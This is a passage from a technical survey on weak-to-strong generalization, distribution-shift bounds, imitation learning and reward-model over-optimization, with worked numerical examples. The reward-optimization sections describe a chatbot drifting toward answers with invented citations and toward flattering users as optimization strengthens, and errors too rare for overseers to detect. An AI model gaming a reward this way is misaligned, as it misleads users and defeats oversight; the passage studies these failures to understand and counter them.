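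Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks, assuming good pretrained features and target inputs that vary in ways the source inputs don't. Where the target closely resembled the source, as with new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fine-tuning the whole network was better. They propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change. In their experiments, the two-step method raised average target accuracy to 69% and source accuracy to 86%.

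Reward models behave somewhat differently from those image models. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 preference pairs. With its pretrained features frozen, the model scored 63.8% on familiar data and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar set of comparisons. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 72.1% and 73.4%, so the features had to change to be useful for judging responses. The best result on HHH-Alignment, 79.8%, came from fine-tuning the model while also training it to keep generating the preferred responses, which limits how far the features move.

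Le and colleagues offer two kinds of direct evidence for harmful drift in weak-to-strong training, both from Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. Students trained with a penalty on drift kept internal representations closer to the pretrained model's than students trained without it. A simple classifier trained on these representations with correct HelpSteer3 labels also did better on Anthropic Helpful, scoring 60.0% compared with 55.1% for one that used the plain student's representations. But the comparison doesn't include the untouched pretrained model, so we can't tell whether plain training damaged useful features or the penalty helped the student learn better ones.

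A loss of this size can also occur without feature distortion. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) froze the features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only a final layer, separately on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the layer trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.2%, while those trained on other datasets scored between 74.0% and 78.4%. Because the features were frozen, distortion can't explain the gap of 4 to 8 points.

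### Anchoring the student to its pretrained self

ANCHOR, the method that Le and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for drift to the preference loss. A frozen copy of the pretrained student processes the same two responses, and the student pays for the distance between its own representations and the copy's:

loss = preference loss + κ · (D_a + D_b)

D = average over the response's tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² / d

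Here h is the list of d numbers that the student computes for a token in its last layer, h₀ is the frozen copy's list, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer with it. Of three nonzero values for κ, the smallest, 0.0001, worked best. The team tried nothing smaller except zero, so an even weaker penalty might work better.

In the team's summary, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the plain method, the confidence method and SEAM. The 60 comparisons overlap considerably, because the net transfer score equals the target gain whenever the student has lost nothing on the source. Some of ANCHOR's results are lower in the full list of accuracies than in the summary, and using the full list reduces the count to 36. On accuracy alone, ANCHOR was best in 11 of the 24 target comparisons.

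On average, ANCHOR was 0.9 points more accurate than the plain student on the targets and 1.1 points more accurate on the sources. A method that only protected transferable features should help mainly on the targets, so ANCHOR may work partly by keeping the student from fitting mistakes in the labels. Applying ANCHOR to a student trained on correct labels would help separate these explanations.

Simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning gave mixed results. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, moving the student's weights a quarter of the way back to their pretrained values raised the target gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 4.12 points. The gain with ANCHOR was 8.19 points. For Qwen with the same source and target, moving the weights back lowered the gain from −0.04 to −4.00, and stopping training early lowered it to −3.17.

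ANCHOR also failed in that Qwen case, with a target gain of −2.61. The accuracies on Anthropic Helpful were as follows:

| Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 59.4% |
| Plain student | 59.4% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 56.8% |
| Student with SEAM | 67.6% |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 58.4% |

Even with correct HelpSteer3 labels, the large model did slightly worse than the small supervisor, so the supervisor's mistakes can't be the main problem. Changing the anchor's strength or the layer it applied to didn't help either. SEAM's result suggests that the large model contained more information about the preferences of Anthropic's annotators than HelpSteer3's preference data could elicit.

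### Disagreement between datasets

If two groups of annotators would often disagree about which response is better, the joint error λ is large, and neither better labels from the same group nor better-preserved features can remove it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found many apparent conflicts of this kind. They treat a preference dataset as the product of three distributions: the prompts, the responses to each prompt, and the labels for each pair of responses. A change in either of the first two is a covariate shift, and a change in the third is a conditional shift. They looked for features of responses that predict the labels. Jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, but less likely to win in the data that Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless come from. Complying with a violent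 or illegal request lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 points in the Anthropic data, while refusing a request lowers it by 31 points on LMArena.

Two datasets can show opposite preferences even if their annotators agree, because the prompts differ too. The same person might like a joke in reply to a casual question on Reddit but not in reply to a request for medical advice. Movva and colleagues give a similar example from another dataset, in which annotators strongly disfavoured responses that mentioned sustainability, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts.

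An experiment that changed only the labels is more convincing. A reward model trained on LMArena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. The team then reversed the labels of the 1,000 training pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and complying. Accuracy on the safety test rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. In this case, the voters' standard caused much of the failure.

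Such conflicts may be the exception. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares how strongly three preference datasets favour various traits and finds similar strengths for most traits. Longer responses did better in all three, for example, but politeness helped in two and made almost no difference in the third. Neither study compares HelpSteer3 with Anthropic Helpful, the pair involved in ANCHOR's worst failure.

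Some of the loss comes from what the source data fail to cover. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low if two reward models can nearly agree on every comparison in the training data and still score the test responses very differently. Low connectivity therefore resembles a large HΔH-divergence. The table shows connectivity to the UltraFeedback test set, along with the typical difference in score between two responses.

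| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Difference in score | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| Reddit preferences | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with a strong focus on safety have low connectivity to UltraFeedback's general requests and led to the lowest accuracy. Connectivity can't fully explain the results, since the Reddit data have the highest connectivity but still led to lower accuracy than UltraFeedback's own data. This may be because the Reddit pairs have smaller score differences, which make them easier to misorder, or because Reddit users have different preferences.

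Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, responses and labelling standards, so the 5.22 points that remain with correct labels are only a rough upper limit on the average effect of disagreement. Training a single large model on correct labels from both HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful could tighten this limit. If the model did as well on each dataset as one trained on that dataset alone, the loss would come from information missing from one dataset, not from disagreement. However, the model might recognize each dataset by its style and apply a different standard to each. To detect disagreement about the same responses, both groups of annotators would have to label the same pairs.

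When the groups do disagree, a reward model needs information about whose preferences apply, and current models are not good at using it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that convey different preferences. The best model gave its highest score to the right response only 49.27% of the time.

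## Shifts that the student causes by its own actions

The target distributions discussed so far, such as data from a new scanner or a second preference dataset, existed before the student did. But when a student takes a sequence of actions, it partly determines its own inputs.

Suppose the hospital trains a robot arm to move an ultrasound probe over a patient's abdomen in 50 moves. The student learns from recordings of the radiologist's scans, so the source inputs are the views that the radiologist's moves lead to. The target inputs are the views that the student's own moves lead to. One wrong move can bring the probe to a view that is in none of the recordings, where the student is more likely to make another wrong move.

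### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of moves, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the student's move differs from the radiologist's, averaged over the views in the radiologist's own scans. Then

student's total cost ≤ supervisor's total cost + T²ε

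The bound follows from considering the first disagreement. Let ε_t be the disagreement rate at move t, so that the average of the ε_t is ε.

1. Until they first disagree, the student and the radiologist see the same views. The probability that the first disagreement comes at move t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that, the student may never see a familiar view again. In the worst case, move t and every later move cost 1 more than the radiologist's would have, which adds T − t + 1.
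3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1). Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, this is at most T · Σ ε_t = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 moves, the bound on the extra cost is 50² × 0.01 = 25. If a mistake did not affect later views, the extra cost would be at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. For a scan of 100 moves, the two figures are 100 and 1.

The student loses an average of 25 extra moves per scan only if all the disagreements come at the first move, so that it goes wrong immediately in half of its scans and loses all 50 moves in each of those. If the risk is 1% at every move and one mistake ruins the rest of the scan, the expected loss is about 10.9 moves, still more than 20 times 0.5.

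The student's views can differ from the radiologist's only in scans where the two have already disagreed, which make up at most a fraction Tε of all scans. Half the L1 divergence used in the classical bounds is therefore at most Tε, or 0.5 here. The shift caused by the new scanner was the same for every student, but in this case a more accurate student also faces a smaller shift.

### Labels for the states the student reaches

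Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the hospital it would work as follows:

1. Record the radiologist's scans and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student move the probe, and save every view it reaches.
3. Ask the radiologist which move they would have made at each of those views.
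4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the student, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the students satisfies

student's total cost ≤ supervisor's total cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest disagreement rate that any model in the class achieves on the views from all the rounds, and u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the total cost if the radiologist takes over immediately afterwards.

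The uTε term comes from handing the radiologist's moves to the student one at a time. When the student makes the first few moves of a scan and the radiologist finishes, letting the student make one more move changes the cost only if the two disagree at that view, and then by at most u. Over all T moves, this adds at most uTε, because ε is now measured on the views that the student itself reaches.

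If the radiologist can correct any mistake at a penalty of 1, the bound on the extra penalty is 0.5 plus the constant. If one wrong move can ruin a whole scan, u is 50 and the bound returns to 25. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger did better than earlier methods on both a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

DAgger trains the student on the kind of view it will encounter, but it doesn't remove the shift entirely, because the radiologist has to label views that no competent scan would include. A supervisor can be much less accurate on such inputs, as AlexNet was on corrupted photographs.

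In both bounds, ε measures how often the student disagrees with the supervisor, not how often it is wrong. If the radiologist always skips the same corner of the liver, a student that checks that corner is counted as making an error. A student that also skips it has an ε of zero, and the bounds guarantee only that it will do no worse than the radiologist.

### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

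The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many demonstrations a student needs. They studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models to predict the next token. For a supervisor that always makes the same move in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

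supervisor's reward − student's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of models in the class and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014R. If a scan simply succeeds or fails, R is 1, and the student's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the radiologist's, whether a scan takes 50 moves or 5,000. If each move can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of moves and the bound grows linearly.

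The proof uses the probability that the student and supervisor disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they see the same states until they first disagree. Training with the logarithmic loss on complete demonstrations keeps this probability small, however long the run is. The older bound remains correct, because a student that errs on 1% of steps can still lose 25 over 50 steps. Under the new result, a longer task need not require more demonstrations to reduce the probability of a disagreement to a given level.

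The result also requires that the model class contain the supervisor and that the models use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that queries the supervisor during training, as DAgger does, can improve on plain imitation for every class. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse on longer runs. However, if the supervisor's moves vary at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the run's length.

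The radiologist may break the first condition by using information that the student lacks, such as how firmly the probe presses on the skin. No model that sees only the images can then match the radiologist exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compared the trained student's distance from the supervisor's distribution of complete outputs with that of the best model in the class. Ideally, the ratio of the first distance to the second would stay constant as outputs get longer. They proved that, for any method that minimizes a sum of losses over individual tokens, the ratio in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the length, even with unlimited data.

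A different method achieves a constant ratio, but it is impractical because it has to compare every pair of models on complete outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant ratio for a simple class of language models with fixed features. The proof of linear growth uses an artificial case in which the best model's distance from the supervisor is exponentially small, so it doesn't show how severe the problem is when the mismatch is larger.

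### Imitating a supervisor that makes random mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, measured the student against a correct expert instead of against its fallible supervisor. At each step, their supervisor follows the expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise makes a move from a noise distribution. In the worst case, a student that learns only from recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to

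(1 − η)^−(H+2)

where H is the number of steps. For 50 steps, this factor is 1.7 if the supervisor errs 1% of the time, but about 109,000 if it errs 20% of the time.

The intuition is probably that the recordings rarely show how a correct run ends. At an error rate of 20%, only about one recording in 70,000 contains 50 correct moves in a row. If the student makes the moves and the supervisor only comments on them, one mistaken comment doesn't send the run off course. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed then grows no faster than the square of H.

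In one experiment, small language models were trained as students to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate sums. The supervisor had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Students reached perfect accuracy when they always wrote their most likely token and learned from the supervisor's feedback on it. Students trained on the supervisor's own text learned nothing, and neither did those that sampled their tokens at random.

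These results concern random errors, and most of the theory assumes that the student knows how often and in what way the supervisor errs. If the student doesn't know this, the theory instead requires that the expert always make the same move in the same state, and that the supervisor make that move clearly more often than any particular wrong one. The radiologist who misreads every image with the bright band doesn't meet this requirement, because the student receives only the wrong answer on those images.

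### Which errors a student picks up from comments on its own text

In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a supervisor's feedback on text the student generated. Developers often use this method to train small language models. Its two main versions are named after the direction of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the forward version, the supervisor chooses a token at each point in the student's text, and the student learns to predict it. In the reverse version, the student chooses the token, and training raises its probability if the supervisor gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if the supervisor gives it a lower one.

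*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the forward or the reverse version passes on a supervisor's mistakes. The models had to score eight items and return the scores as a list. The team trained supervisors to end the list one score early about 20% of the time, an error the students almost never made before training. After 42 training steps, the forward version had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families, while the reverse version had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

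The likely reason is that a student learns little about a choice it hardly ever makes. Let p be the student's probability of the error at some point in the text and q the supervisor's. In a simplified analysis, the student's log-odds of the error, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at these relative speeds:

forward: 2(q − p)

reverse: 2p(1 − p) · [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

If q is 20% and p is 0.07%, the forward speed is 0.40 and the reverse speed is 0.008. Li and colleagues found that the analysis correctly predicts which version passes on the error, but not how fast. In a more direct test, they tripled the strength of the reverse update at the point where the list could end early, changed nothing else, and found that the students picked up the error within 42 steps.

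The reverse version also needed very little to pass on the error by itself. The next table shows results for one pair of models, whose supervisor made the error in 19.4% of its answers.

| Student's error rate before training | Rise after 42 steps of the reverse version, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | Less than 0.05 |
| 0.05% | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | 11.7 |
| 1.3% | 19.8 |
| 3.8% | 16.5 |

The threshold lies between 0.05% and 0.11% in this pair and between 0.09% and 0.33% in a second pair. An overseer would need to sample about 2,700 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs at a rate of 0.11%. Tests that use only the student's most likely answer can miss the error entirely, and in the first pair they missed it even after the student had learned the error.

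A student below the threshold can still acquire the supervisor's error later. After 210 training steps, three of eight students in the first pair made the error about as often as the supervisor, while the other five still almost never made it. An error can also spread through a related choice. One student often wrote too many items but never too few. The faulty supervisor corrected the long lists but also taught the student to end 9% of its lists early. A supervisor without the fault corrected the long lists just as well and didn't teach the student to end lists early.

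The supervisors in these experiments were larger than their students, and most of the errors depended on a single token. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget (the learning rate times the number of prompts and steps), students picked up the supervisor's typical phrases no matter how rare those phrases had been in the students' own text. The threshold may therefore appear only when the training budget is small.

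### When the student's mistakes confuse the supervisor

On-policy distillation also requires the supervisor to judge text that follows the student's mistakes. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that solve problems by writing code, running it and reading the output. A wrong tool call puts a misleading result into the text, and everything after it builds on that result. In 800 sampled runs, the gap between student and supervisor widened sharply after a series of wrong calls. The supervisor's own predictions also became less certain, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that its guidance had become unreliable.

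Their method gives less weight to the supervisor where the two models are far apart. Let d_k be the average gap at step k, measured by how much their log-probabilities for the student's tokens differ. Apart from a small constant and an upper limit, the weight of step k is

w_k = d₁ / d_k

If the gap is 0.2 at the first step and 0.8 after a bad tool call, the supervisor's weight falls to 0.25. If the student recovers and the gap shrinks to 0.25, the weight rises to 0.8.

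| Treatment of the supervisor's guidance | Average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|
| Equal weight at every step | 34.7 |
| None after the first wrong tool call | 31.9 |
| Weight falls by a fixed 10% per step after the first wrong call | 37.1 |
| Weight depends on the gap | 43.0 |

Ignoring the supervisor after the first mistake gave the worst result, so its later guidance must still have been useful overall. The team didn't measure how often that guidance was wrong, and uncertainty is only a rough substitute for that measurement. The gap between student and supervisor can also be large because only the student is wrong, and the method then gives less weight to good guidance. If both make the same mistake, the gap is small and the mistake gets nearly full weight.

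### Optimizing a learned reward

A chatbot trained against a reward model also changes its own test distribution, since its answers move towards whatever the reward model overrates. In the usual method, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original chatbot. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is

KL = Σ new share · log(new share / old share)

summed over all possible answers. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the best solution can be written down exactly:

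new share ∝ old share · e^(reward/β)

A small β therefore means strong optimization.

Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer to medical questions. Careful answers make up 49.5% and have a true quality of 0.8. Vague answers make up another 49.5% and have a true quality of 0.4. The remaining 1% cite invented studies and have a true quality of 0. The reward model scores careful and vague answers correctly, but gives the answers with invented studies a reward of 1 because they impressed the raters. Its average error on the chatbot's original answers is only 0.01.

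| β | Average reward | Average true quality | Answers with invented studies | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 5% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 13% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 52% | 2.06 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 99.8% | 4.58 |

Mild optimization helps because it replaces vague answers with careful ones. Strong optimization replaces both with answers that cite invented studies, while the average reward keeps rising. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the output with the highest reward has a 2% share and the lowest acceptability.

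Making the reward model more accurate on average doesn't prevent this. If only one answer in a million cited invented studies, the average error would be 0.000001, but those answers would still get the highest reward, and with a small enough β they would make up most of the student's output. So for any average error above zero, the policy that the reward model scores highest can actually be the worst one. This is an error–regret mismatch, where regret means the quality lost compared with the best possible policy.

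A guarantee is possible if every answer is common enough. If each answer has a share of at least p and the average error is e, the reward model's error on any single answer is at most e/p. The answer that the reward model scores highest is then at most 2e/p worse than the best one. In the example, e and p are both 0.01, so the limit is 2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering e to 0.0001 would give a useful limit of 0.02. But there are so many possible long answers that most have a share too small to give a useful limit at any realistic e.

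A test with mild optimization can even be misleading, because a fault that becomes rarer under mild optimization can become more common under stronger optimization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a fault becomes more common if the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among answers with the fault than among those without it. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. Of these, 10% have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, while the honest answers have a reward of 0.5. With mild optimization (β = 0.5), the share of flattering answers falls from 50% to 38%. With stronger optimization (β = 0.125), it rises to 85%, because flattering answers with a reward of 1 now make up most of the chatbot's answers.

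*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. When they optimized an imperfect reward model, the score from the stronger one eventually fell, whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the highest-scoring of several answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the strength of optimization. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate similarly.

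### What limits and repeated checks can do

A developer can't bound this shift by measuring a divergence before training. The rows of the table start from the same chatbot and the same reward model, but they lead to four different target distributions. A bound that covered every policy training might produce would have to cover one that gives only invented studies, so it would be useless. The developer therefore has to limit how far the policy can move or keep measuring the divergence as it moves.

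Picking the best of n answers can make an answer at most n times as common as before, so the density-ratio bound applies with a ratio of n. If 1% of answers cite invented studies and the supervisor scores those answers highest, picking the best of 16 raises their share to 15%, close to the limit of 16%. With 256 answers, the share is 92%. The KL divergence for the best of n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 4.5 for 256 answers.

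A limit on the KL divergence is looser. With a limit of 2, an answer's share can rise from 1% to 58%, or from one in a million to 18%. The divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A chatbot that gave only careful answers would have a divergence of 0.70 and a quality of 0.8, while the chatbot in the row for β = 0.1 has nearly the same divergence and a quality of 0.69. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that developers who watch only the reward and the KL divergence will see nothing wrong as quality falls. They need a separate measure of quality that isn't part of the training objective.

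*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes two such measurements, both with a second reward model as the standard. In training runs of 600 steps, the second model scored 10% of the answers. For the best-of-n method, one can even measure the shift in advance. The researchers drew 256 answers to each prompt and sorted them by the first model's reward. If one picks n of the N answers at random and keeps the best, the answer in position i from the bottom is the one kept with probability

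C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the second model's scores with these weights gives the expected quality for any n up to 256. This works because the best-of-n method only reweights answers that the original model already gives. It can still miss a fault too rare to appear among the sampled answers.

With reinforcement learning, checks have to continue during training, but they can become more informative as the fault spreads. A random sample of 50 of the original chatbot's answers has a 39% chance of including an invented study, and the chance rises to 99.9% at β = 0.1. The developer can then correct the labels and retrain the reward model, much as DAgger collects new labels for the states that the student reaches. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeating this retraining slows over-optimization, but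 each round helps less than the one before.

New labels help only if the people who give them can recognize the fault, which here requires someone to look up the citations. The invented studies got a high reward because they impressed the raters. If the same raters judge the new answers without looking up the citations, they will approve more invented studies in every round, and the retrained reward model will give those answers a high score based on even more data.

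## Large pretrained students and what the bounds leave out

The classical bounds gave useful numbers for the hospital because the model class contained only two or three ways of reading a scan. A large language model can learn almost any rule, including rules that only detect where a text came from. Suppose a company trains a student on labelled exam questions from Indian medical schools and uses it on American ones. Spelling, units and drug names might let a fine-tuned model identify the country with 1% error. The H-divergence is then 2 · (1 − 2 · 0.01) = 1.96, close to its maximum of 2, and half the HΔH-divergence is at least 0.98. With a source error of 5%, the bound on the target error is at least 1.03, even if the correct answers are the same in both countries.

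The sampling-error term in Theorem 2 is even less helpful. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 trillion unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

### Tighter bounds for neural networks

One remedy is to charge for how far training moved the model instead of for everything the class can represent. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, proved such a bound for tasks with more than two possible answers. It applies to a distribution Q over models, for example a trained network with small random changes to its weights. P is a similar distribution that one has to choose before seeing the training data. The sampling term is

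√((KL(Q‖P) + log √(4m) + log(1/δ)) / (2m))

where m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.16 if the KL divergence is 500 and 0.50 if it is 5,000. A student that stays close to its pretrained weights could therefore have a small sampling term, whatever its size. The full bound also contains the source error, a divergence that can depend on the trained model, and a version of λ for the samples at hand. Sicilia and colleagues studied these terms on more than 12,000 models and five datasets. Estimating λ still required target labels.

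Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid λ by searching for one plausible way in which the student could be wrong:

1. Measure the student's error on source examples with correct labels.
2. Train a second model, the critic, to agree with the student on the source and disagree with it on the target. The critic is a linear classifier that uses the student's own features or outputs.
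3. Calculate how much more often the two disagree on the target than on the source, and add this to the student's source error.

Apart from sampling error, the bound for a student h and a critic h′ is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

If h′ were the correct labelling function, both sides would be equal. The bound therefore holds whenever the critic's disagreement with the student rises at least as much as the correct labelling function's does. This assumption is fairly mild, because the critic was trained to make that rise large and the correct function was not chosen for that purpose. With 5,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the bound adds only 0.05 for sampling error.

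Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets against methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error. "Aligned features" come from methods such as DANN, which make source and target features look alike.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error, ordinary features | True error within prediction, ordinary features | True error within prediction, aligned features |
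|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.11 | 12% | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.07 | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on the student's features | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on the student's outputs | 0.15 | 99% | 75% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 0.08 | 76% | 42% |

The most reliable version was too pessimistic by 28 percentage points on average, but it still gave nontrivial limits, which the classical bounds usually don't. Aligned features can make the bound too low because they leave few differences between source and target for the critic to use. In the earlier example with the two intervals, source and target have identical distributions of representations, so every critic disagrees with the student equally often on both. The bound is therefore zero, even though the student gets every target answer wrong.

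Wrong source labels cause a similar failure. In the earlier example, where a student copies a radiologist's 20% error rate and there is no shift, this bound is also zero if the source error is measured against the radiologist's labels, because no critic can find a rise in disagreement. The experiments tested only image classifiers, with correct source labels. Rosenfeld and Garg called trustworthy bounds for deep networks under shift an open problem, and their method relies on an assumption that nobody can fully check without target labels.

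### What pretraining and training contribute

The divergence measures how the labelled data differ from the target data, but it does not account for the student's pretraining data. A language model that learns from labelled Indian exam questions and is tested on American ones has probably already read American medical textbooks, so its features may represent the same disease similarly in both sets. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining may make their experiments look too encouraging. Their students' pretraining data contained human answers to many kinds of question, while future models may need to use knowledge that no person has written down.

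The bounds also treat all models that fit the labels alike, although training finds some much more readily than others. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example with film reviews. The supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly using just those two words. It then copies every mistake and is useless on reviews that contain neither word. A linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of text, can't isolate the two words so easily. It has to use something closer to the review's overall opinion, which also works on reviews that contain neither word.

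### How far students copied mistakes in 2023

Burns and colleagues directly measured how much students copied their supervisors on inputs from the labelled distribution. Students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have copied the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

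Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large pretrained model to reproduce from limited data. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

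Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student then matched the correct answers better than the labels it had learned from. The method helped less, or did harm, when student and supervisor were similar in size.

### How neighbours correct a wrong label

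Lang and colleagues explain correction by the student's tendency to give similar inputs the same answer. Suppose a radiologist labels five scans of healthy tissue, calling scan A a tumour and scans B, C, D and E healthy. Two scans are joined if they look alike to the student. In this example, A is joined to B, C and D, and D is joined to E. If the student must give joined scans the same answer, it has to call all five healthy or all five tumours.

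Suppose instead that A, B and C all have the bright band, so the radiologist labels all three as tumours. These three are joined only to one another, and D is joined only to E.

| Mislabelled scans | Labels the student contradicts if it copies the mistake | Labels it contradicts if it corrects the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A only, joined to correctly labelled scans | 4 | 1 |
| A, B and C, joined only to one another | 0 | 3 |

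Training the student to fit the labels corrects the isolated mistake but reproduces the systematic one. The same graph also determines the student's answers for unlabelled scans. The student classifies an unlabelled scan from the new machine as healthy if it is connected to D, and as a tumour if it is connected to the mislabelled group.

The theory replaces the rule about joined scans with two weaker conditions. The student has to be robust, which means that it gives the same answer to an input and its neighbours in most cases. The data also need to have expansion: large groups of correctly labelled inputs must have many mislabelled neighbours. The number c measures this and is 0 if the two kinds are never neighbours. Let α be the supervisor's error rate among labelled inputs with a particular correct answer, which must be below one half. For a student that is robust everywhere and fits the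 labels well enough, Theorem 4.1 gives

student's error ≤ imitation error + α · (1 − 1.5c)

The triangle inequality bounds the student's error by its imitation error plus α, and using the neighbours lowers this bound by 1.5cα. If α = 20%, c = 0.8 and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of these inputs, the triangle inequality allows an error of 40%, while the new bound is 16%. This is below the supervisor's error α, so the new bound proves that the student is better than its supervisor, which the classical bounds cannot do.

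Theorem 4.1 covers only the labelled distribution, but Theorem 4.2 covers a shifted target, namely inputs the supervisor never labelled. It requires these inputs to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. For a student that is robust everywhere, and apart from a minimum set by the smallest groups that expand, the target error is at most

(imitation error − cα) / (c · (1 − 2α))

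With the same numbers as before, this is about 8%.

Lang and colleagues estimated expansion for the film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours. The table gives the largest error in five training runs.

| Correct answer | Estimated c | Rule's error, labelled reviews | Bound | Student's error | Bound, unlabelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 37% | 16% |
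| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 33% | 29% |

The student corrected the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones, consistent with the bounds. It also did much better than chance on reviews that the rule couldn't label. Density ratios are useless for those reviews because labelled and unlabelled reviews have no inputs in common. Lang and colleagues needed correct labels to estimate c. They also searched heuristically for the groups with the fewest neighbours, so the true c could be lower and the guarantee weaker.

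### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

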